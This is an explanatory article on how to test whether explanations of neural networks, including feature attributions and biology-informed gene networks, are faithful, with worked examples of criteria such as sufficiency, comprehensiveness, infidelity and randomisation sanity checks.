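# Testing whether explanations of neural networks are faithful: post-hoc methods and biology-informed networks

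## What a faithful explanation is, and the kinds tested here

An explanation of a neural network is an account of how the network arrives at its outputs. It may list the inputs that mattered, identify the internal parts responsible, or give reasons in plain language. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what the network computes. Many explanations look convincing without being faithful, and nobody can tell the difference by looking, so researchers have devised tests.

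### Inside a trained network

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the activity of 2,000 genes in a tumour, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Each node in the first layer after the input multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with those values, and so on until the last layer gives the output, say an estimate of the patient's risk. The nodes between input and output are called hidden nodes, or neurons, and a node's value for a particular input is its activation. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the right answers.

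Anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight, but the weights alone explain very little. A layer of 256 nodes that takes 2,000 genes as input has 512,000 weights, and large language models have billions. A weight of 0.8 between two hidden nodes is meaningful only to someone who knows what the nodes represent, and training doesn't label them.

Researchers disagree about how far people can supply the labels afterwards. For years most thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in an essay that most neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In *I Can See Everything*,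 the blogger thezvi quotes the essay's higher estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, but warns that the jump from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a label for part of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. Because a neuron's label is itself an explanation, it needs testing too.

### The kinds of explanation

Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the network is trained. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output.

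The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. It misses a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving all the features gradually from a baseline value $x'$ to their actual value $x$ and averaging the gradient along the way:

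$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. DeepLIFT also gives a score of 1. It compares the activations for the input with those for a reference input and passes the difference in output back through the network, layer by layer. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which in game theory divides a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in many different orders, and scores each feature by the average change in output when it is added.

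Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all need a stand-in for an "absent" feature, and their scores depend on which stand-in is chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings).

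Other methods look at the hidden nodes. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry the information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that this does not show that the model uses it. (They work for Guide Labs, a company whose own models have interpretability constraints from the start of training, so they have an interest in the weaknesses of post-hoc methods.)

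Sparse autoencoders are meant for concepts that are spread over several neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together represent "cat", 1 and 3 represent "chair", and 2 and 3 represent "bread". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A person or another AI then names each feature after the inputs that activate it. These names can oversimplify what a feature responds to. For example, a feature that researchers labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no visible connection to God.

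A circuit is a larger claim, namely that a specific subset of the network's parts and connections produces a particular behaviour. Researchers have often built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons give an equally sparse description, and they trace circuits through neurons instead.

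Language models can also explain their own answers, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the step-by-step working written before the answer. These explanations are the easiest to read, but nothing in ordinary training requires them to match the computation that produced the answer.

Biology-informed networks, also called visible neural networks, are designed to be interpretable without reverse engineering. Their designers name each hidden node after a gene or a pathway (a set of genes or proteins that act together in one cellular process) and allow only the connections that a biological database lists. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers that use such networks and describes the design as intrinsically interpretable. A node's importance score is meant to measure how much, for example, DNA repair matters to a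 prediction. However, the nodes are named before training, so it is an open question in each case whether a trained node still represents the gene or pathway it is named after.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All the tests rest on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took this distinction from earlier work and, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop blurring it. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached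 its prediction.

Their second thought experiment shows why user studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Asking people to grade the explanations does not solve the problem either, because anyone who knew enough about the model to grade them would not need them.

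Biologists face the same problem when they check a list of genes against the literature. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, applied six attribution methods to networks that predict cancer survival and counted how many of the 100 top-ranked genes appeared in four databases of cancer genes and drug targets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs by passing it back through the network, had the most matches. But it picked out markedly fewer genes statistically linked to survival than DeepSHAP did, a version of SHAP for neural networks. A database match shows that the list agrees with what oncologists already believe, but the network may have relied on entirely different genes.

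The pressure to produce plausible explanations is even stronger for language models, because their training rewards text that people find convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the emphasis on plausibility over faithfulness in their self-explanations partly to this training and partly to researchers, who mostly evaluate how the explanations look to people.

In medicine, an unfaithful gene ranking can lead a laboratory to pursue the wrong drug target, or a doctor to trust a prediction based on an artefact of the data. An evaluator who approves an AI system because its stated reasons sound plausible may miss what causes its behaviour.

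Jacovi and Goldberg caution that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation, which applies directly to biology-informed networks. They also caution that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. Researchers can't observe the degree of faithfulness directly, so they measure proxies for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

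### Three questions and two genes

Faithfulness means that an explanation matches the one network it explains. Readers usually want to know more than that, and they tend to confuse faithfulness with two other questions: whether an equally accurate network would give the same explanation, and whether the explanation is true of the world the data came from.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose two genes have equal values in every patient in the training data, perhaps because one protein switches both on. Network A has learned to output twice the value of gene 1, and network B twice the value of gene 2. Both genes have a value of 1 in the average patient and 3 in a new patient.

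| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the average patient | 2 | 2 |
| Output for the new patient | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution to gene 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Attribution to gene 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Output after lowering gene 1 alone to 1 | 2 | 6 |

With the average patient as baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the usual form of SHAP all give these attributions, and all of them are faithful. Network A does depend on gene 1 alone, but an analyst who happened to train network B, which is exactly as accurate, would report gene 2. Neither analyst would know which gene drives the disease. The cause could be either gene, both, or only the protein that switches them on, and data from more patients of the same sort would not distinguish these possibilities. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available observations fit many explanations equally well. *The Dead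 Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same failure underlies much of the fragility of interpretability research.

The networks' outputs differ only in the last row of the table, where gene 1 is lowered and gene 2 stays the same. No patient in the data has this combination. The difference shows what each network computes, but finding out what gene 1 does biologically requires lowering it in living cells.

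The example also challenges an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many published tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. On this assumption, a method that explains A and B differently must be unfaithful, but here it is the correct method. The assumption holds in this case only if "the same predictions" covers every conceivable input, including patients who do not exist.

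Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. With the two genes, a faithful ranking must put gene 1 first for network A and gene 2 first for network B, a stable ranking must be the same for both networks, and a complete ranking must have no ties. They propose averaging the scores over many retrained models and accepting ties. They also retrained models on 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%, but those models were gradient-boosted decision trees, not neural networks.

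In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, in the order of the training examples, or in which nodes were randomly switched off during training. They kept the networks with nearly the best accuracy and compared attributions only where two networks gave the same prediction. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap in the top features, but on images the three sources of randomness differed less. They caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms, and the attribution methods also add some disagreement.

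The cancer study by Zuo and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. They trained 50 networks per cancer type on 2,000 genes and compared the lists of the top 100 genes using an index that is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical lists. Two random lists would share 5 genes on average. DeepSHAP reached a median above 0.41 in one type of brain tumour, or about 44 shared genes. Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values and records the loss of accuracy, scored about 0.02 across the cancers, or about 7 shared genes. The networks were also trained on different subsets of the patients, so starting weights explain only part of the disagreement.

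Making an explanation truer to the world can make it less faithful to the network. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two forms of SHAP. The interventional form breaks the link between a feature and its correlates, and gives the scores in the table. The observational form keeps that link. Once gene 2 is known to be 3, gene 1 must also be 3, so gene 2 gets credit in network A whenever it is added first. Averaged over both orders, each gene scores 2 in both networks. The two analysts would now agree, but each would be giving credit to a gene that their network does not use. The paper found this in real health records, where body mass index received credit in a model that never had it as an input.

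They then tested both forms on tasks with a measurable goal. In a loan model, resetting the features that interventional SHAP ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default much more than resetting those that observational SHAP ranked highest, as expected of scores that follow the model. For biology, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and constructed a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational SHAP, the less faithful form, recovered more of the 40 genes.

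For data from real patients, the correct explanation is not known in advance. *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023) found on real tumour data that ranking genes by importance was not enough to identify biomarkers robustly, and also used simulated data to find out why.

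## State what the explanation claims and choose a criterion

Suppose an analyst explains a patient's predicted risk by naming 20 of the 2,000 genes that the network received. The analyst might mean that those 20 genes are enough for the network to reach its prediction, or that the network would predict something else without them. If every gene also has a score, the analyst might mean that the scores predict how much the output moves when the genes change. One of these claims can be true of a network while another is false, so whether the explanation is faithful depends on which claim the analyst is making. The analyst therefore has to specify the claim before choosing a criterion, the formula or procedure used to measure faithfulness.

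### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

The usual criteria for "enough" and "needed" come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. They call the selected part of an input a rationale. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its original prediction, for example a probability of 0.9 that a film review is positive. Write $x_R$ for the input reduced to the rationale, and $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input with the rationale taken out. Then

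$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

"Sufficiency" is a confusing name, because it measures how much the score drops when only the rationale remains, so lower values are better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the rationale is removed, so higher values are better. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly drove its prediction.

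Infidelity applies to numerical scores. Let $\phi$ be the list of attribution scores and $I$ a change subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a set of changes that the analyst specifies:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $\phi^\top I$ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, so lower values are better. All three criteria also depend on what replaces a removed input, which is 0 in the example below.

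Take a network with three inputs, each equal to 1, that computes

$$s = 0.6\max(a,b) + 0.4c$$

Inputs $a$ and $b$ back each other up, since either alone produces the full 0.6. The original score is 1.

| Rationale | Score with only these inputs | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
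| a and c | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Input $a$ is a better explanation than $c$ on sufficiency but a worse one on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because $a$ can support more of the score by itself but isn't needed when $b$ is present. The same reversal happens between the two pairs. Naming all three inputs would give the best possible value on both criteria, so comparisons only make sense between rationales of the same size.

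The reversal comes from the interaction between $a$ and $b$. If each input added its own amount to the score, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always sum to the same total, here 1, and could not rank two rationales differently. They do sum to 1 for $c$, but only to 0.4 for $a$, because $b$ can take its place. If the network had needed $a$ and $b$ together, the sum for $a$ would have been above 1. An analyst can therefore learn something about how the inputs interact by computing both criteria, but not from either one alone.

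The same infidelity formula can reverse the ranking of two attributions when the analyst changes which inputs to remove. Removing one input at a time changes the score by 0, 0 and 0.4, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0. Shapley values split the 0.6 shared by $a$ and $b$ equally and give (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with an infidelity of 0.06. If the analyst removes pairs of inputs, the first attribution predicts no drop for $a$ and $b$, but the score falls by 0.6. Its infidelity rises to 0.12, while the Shapley values stay at 0.06.

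*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the three criteria can each rank a different explanation first. The proof uses a function of four inputs, with a score of 20 when all are present, and three candidate attributions. The top two features of each attribution form its rationale. One attribution exactly matches the change in score from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0, but its rationale ranks last on the other two criteria. The second has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14). The function never decreases when an input is restored, so the criteria can disagree even when the model doesn't behave strangely.

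Reversals also occur on real data. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words for a network that classifies film reviews, averaging each criterion over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words, had a lower comprehensiveness than gradients (0.129 against 0.142) but a better sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better). These gaps are small compared with the gap to random rankings, which had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, beat both attention and gradients on both criteria. So the criteria often agree about which methods are clearly bad, and the choice of criterion matters most when methods perform similarly.

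### Why the word "faithful" does not settle the choice

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed way to compare an explanation with a model's reasoning, so published tests rely on assumptions instead. Besides the assumption about models with identical predictions, they identify the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Someone who accepts this assumption can change an input slightly, confirm that the output stays the same, and treat a changed explanation as evidence against the method.

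Tests that delete words instead assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. The assumption fails in the example above because the contribution of $a$ depends on whether $b$ is present.

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to see what each test commits an analyst to. They describe a criterion by three choices:

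- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs to set beside the original;
- the assessment, meaning the response of the model that counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, the input without the rationale, and its assessment is the drop in the model's score, so no averaging is needed. Averaging this drop over rationales of several lengths changes only the comparisons, but it gives a different criterion. Infidelity uses a squared error as its assessment. A related criterion draws random groups of features and aggregates with a correlation, so attribution scores can rate well if they rise and fall with the true changes in the model's output, even if their sizes are wrong.

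They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and checked that each rewritten version ranks explanations as the original does. The scheme covers only attributions and rationales, and only tests that change the input and leave the model alone. For these cases, they argue that the criteria all treat faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour but differ on what the explanation is supposed to be accurate about. A list of features alone doesn't specify this. If they are right, a better metric won't end the disagreement, and the choice of criterion has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

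Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The law requires the notice to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation requires these to describe factors the lender actually scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among them. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

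Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting narrows the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused credit instead of granting it and should show applicants where they fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualifies. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow such a reference but illustrate their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

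Factors that act together are harder to treat. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

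Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, as with $a$ and $b$ above. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the matter open, so a lender that uses Shapley values has to argue that applicants should be told each factor's share of responsibility. This is a modest result for such an elaborate scheme, but an auditor can use it to identify which decision to ask about.

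### Whether the disagreement makes faithfulness a poor goal

A more pessimistic view is that faithfulness has too many conflicting measures to be worth designing for. Shanklin and colleagues link this conclusion to *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), which studies graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, meaning a set of linked items such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and repeatedly update each item with information from its neighbours. An explanation is a part of the graph.

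Azzolin and colleagues found that the measures are not interchangeable. They ranked three models by the sufficiency of their explanations, and the top two swapped places when different changes to the rest of the graph were permitted. But they base their statement that faithfulness is "not always a sensible design goal" on another result. Some graph networks are injective, meaning that different inputs always lead to different internal values, so every part of the graph can affect the output at least slightly. When such a network classifies a whole graph, the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole graph, which is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned.

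The result applies to perfect faithfulness, and Azzolin and colleagues note that a smaller explanation can still be faithful enough. They recommend that anyone who reports a faithfulness score also publish the settings behind it, since a bank, for example, could otherwise choose settings that make its explanations look more faithful.

Some faults in the measures can also be repaired. For example, comprehensiveness doesn't penalise irrelevant inputs. The rationale $c$ would still score 0.4 if it also included an input that the network ignores. Azzolin and colleagues prove that common measures for graphs have this weakness, and propose deleting a fixed number of links from the explanation instead of all of them or a fixed proportion. In a test on artificial graphs, they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%. An existing measure rose slightly, from 18 to 21 out of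 100, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

Abandoning the tests would also leave some serious failures undetected. Self-explainable graph networks select part of the graph and are supposed to base their prediction on it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that the selected part can be unrelated to how the network infers the label.

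### What attribution scores cannot establish

People often read an attribution score as a claim about what would happen if the feature changed. In one clinical-trial analysis, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are unsafe for a large class of methods.

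The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline inputs $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the score its function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

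Two models with a single feature illustrate the problem. The feature's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. Model A outputs the feature itself. Model B's output rises twice as fast, reaches 1.5 when the feature is 0.75, and then falls at the same rate, so it is also 1 at the actual value. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for the feature in both models. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8. The score correctly gives the change in output from the baseline, but it doesn't show whether a further increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

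The general theorem concerns any two candidate behaviours of the model near the input, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the attribution and must decide which behaviour the model has. Call one behaviour the default. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the alternative when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the default when that is correct. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

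$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No rule does better than guessing. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always choosing the alternative hypothesis gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The theorem has two main conditions. The feature must be continuous, with some baseline values outside the range in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the candidate behaviours near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and their scores do reveal the behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements for attribution methods, and the theorem is about what their scores then fail to reveal. Sarpong and Commey misread it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can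 satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so trained networks might behave better in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, and checked the answers by changing the feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, where the networks had probably learned simple functions, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

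The direct changes that supplied the true answers are also the remedy. To learn whether a network responds to a feature within some range, an analyst can set the feature to random values in that range and watch the output. An observed change is proof of a response, so there are no false alarms. The risk is missing a response, and it shrinks with every query as long as the output cannot change too abruptly. If the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the feature, the range has width $\delta$ and the smallest response of interest is $\varepsilon$, then $n$ queries detect it with a probability of at least

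$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply for groups of features that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten features at about the same reliability. Direct queries also test only what the analyst thought to check, so they are best for a specific suspicion, such as whether a network that reads X-rays responds to the hospital's watermark.

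### Why agreement with experts is a different test

Medicine seems to offer an easier way to check explanations, because experts already know which evidence matters. Guidelines for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, specify where to look for each condition. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four networks, each to detect one heart condition, applied 13 attribution methods, and measured how much of the relevance fell in the region the guidelines specify.

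For ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, the relevant part of the trace under the guidelines is the ST segment, a low stretch between two peaks. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned 4.6% of its relevance to this segment. For the same network and recordings, a variant that uses only the sign of each input value assigned it 63.8%. Random scores would have given it 38.1%.

The percentages don't show which method is closer to the network's computation, though a cardiologist would trust the variant more. If the network detects ischaemia from the tall peaks, the 4.6% is nearer the truth, and the 63.8% makes the network look more medically sound than it is. Altering the ST segment and measuring the output would help to decide between them. Gumpfer and colleagues did not test whether either method matches the network's computation, and they state that their study measures plausibility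 and cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Their study does show that the choice of method can determine whether a network appears to follow medical practice.

Other results from Gumpfer and colleagues show how an explanation can agree with experts for the wrong reason. In right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, the guideline region contains the tallest part of the trace. The unmodified method put 97.0% of its relevance in that region, probably because it gives more relevance to large input values everywhere. They also scored the height of the trace itself, which involves no network. This put 60.7% of the score in the guideline region, compared with 31.9% for random scores, and agreed with the experts better than three of the 13 attribution methods did.

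The film review results support the same conclusion. Attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, although LIME had better sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels in faithfulness tests at all, partly because explanations of wrong predictions should be as testable as explanations of right ones. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well include evidence that no expert would use. Comparing an explanation with expert judgment becomes informative after the explanation has passed a faithfulness test, because a mismatch is then a reason to doubt the network.

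The table pairs each kind of claim with a test, and lists the choices to report with the result.

| Claim | Suitable test | Report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| These inputs are enough for the prediction | Sufficiency: keep only these inputs | Number of inputs kept, and what replaces the rest |
| The prediction depends on these inputs | Comprehensiveness: remove them together | Number of inputs removed, and what replaces them |
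| The inputs are in the right order of importance | Remove them in that order and average the loss of score | The cut-offs, and the result for a random order |
| The scores predict the size of changes | Infidelity | Which changes, and whether to single inputs or groups |
| The output responds to this input within a given range | Query the model directly across the range | The range, the smallest response that counts, and the number of queries |
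| The network relies on the same evidence as experts | A faithfulness test, then a comparison with expert opinion | Both results separately |

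## Run the same method on an untrained network

The tests in this table are wasted effort if the explanation method hardly responds to the network. An analyst can check this first by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and running the method again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its explanation looks much the same as the trained network's, or scores just as well, the trained network's explanation is not evidence of what that network learned.

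### The procedure

1. Copy the network, keep the inputs and all settings of the explanation method, and redraw the weights at random.
2. Run the method on the copy.
3. Compare the results. Attribution scores for the same input should change. A finding with a score of its own, such as the accuracy of a probe, should score lower on the copy.
4. Repeat with fresh random weights, and report the trained network's result next to the whole range of random results.

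The analyst has to decide how much of the network to randomise. Redrawing all the weights at once gives the simplest null comparison, which runs the same analysis where the claimed structure is absent. A cascade redraws the weights layer by layer, from the output towards the input, and shows at what point the explanation changes. Redrawing only one layer shows how much the explanation depends on that layer.

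Another null comparison is to shuffle the training labels among the examples at random and train a new network on them. A large network can memorise these labels, so its weights are trained but don't capture any real relation between inputs and labels. Researchers also use this control for biology-informed networks.

### Saliency maps that barely change

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed these checks and tried them on image classifiers. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a picture in which the important pixels stand out. They randomised Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in 17 stages from the top down. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels for images of handwritten digits and clothes. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than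 guessing on new ones.

The study used four measures to compare two maps. Two were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one with the plus and minus signs and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark the important regions coarsely. Guided Backpropagation failed because its pictures hardly changed however many layers were random. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each node on the way back to the input, which makes the pictures much cleaner. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

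Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and randomised maps reflected this similarity. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Suppose, for example, that a network outputs a weighted sum of the pixels in a four-pixel image. Each pixel's gradient is then its weight, and both methods (with a black image as the baseline) multiply that weight by the pixel's brightness.

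| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Score | Random weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

If we ignore signs, the two sets of scores are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the correlation is −0.33, and it would average 0 over many random networks. Black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to get large scores, so the map largely reproduces the image. Someone who sees only the map could easily mistake it for an explanation.

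### Objections to the test

A method can fail this test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else to see. An untrained network may also respond to the digit, so similar maps for the trained and untrained networks could both be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map has to differ from an untrained network's. In one set, each image contained a digit and often an extra shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another set, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of random networks. These example maps are thin support for the method's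 accuracy in general, but they do show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to both the measurement and the randomisation. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the scores in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Pure noise has a covariance of about 0, so a method that returned random numbers without using the network at all would get top marks. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they do so well.

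Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the cascade. If those layers don't respond to a plain patch of water, no layer above them can, and a faithful explanation has to give the patch a score of 0 both before and after randomising the upper layers. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of nodes are the same size, but activations in one are at least ten times as large as in the other. Under random weights, when the strong group's total contribution to a node above is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

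Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network and found that the outputs before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful explanation of such a network should therefore stay partly the same.

They then compared the randomisation results with those of an occlusion test, which replaces the image regions that an explanation scores highest with blurred copies and records how the model's output changes. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although they had looked worse under randomisation.

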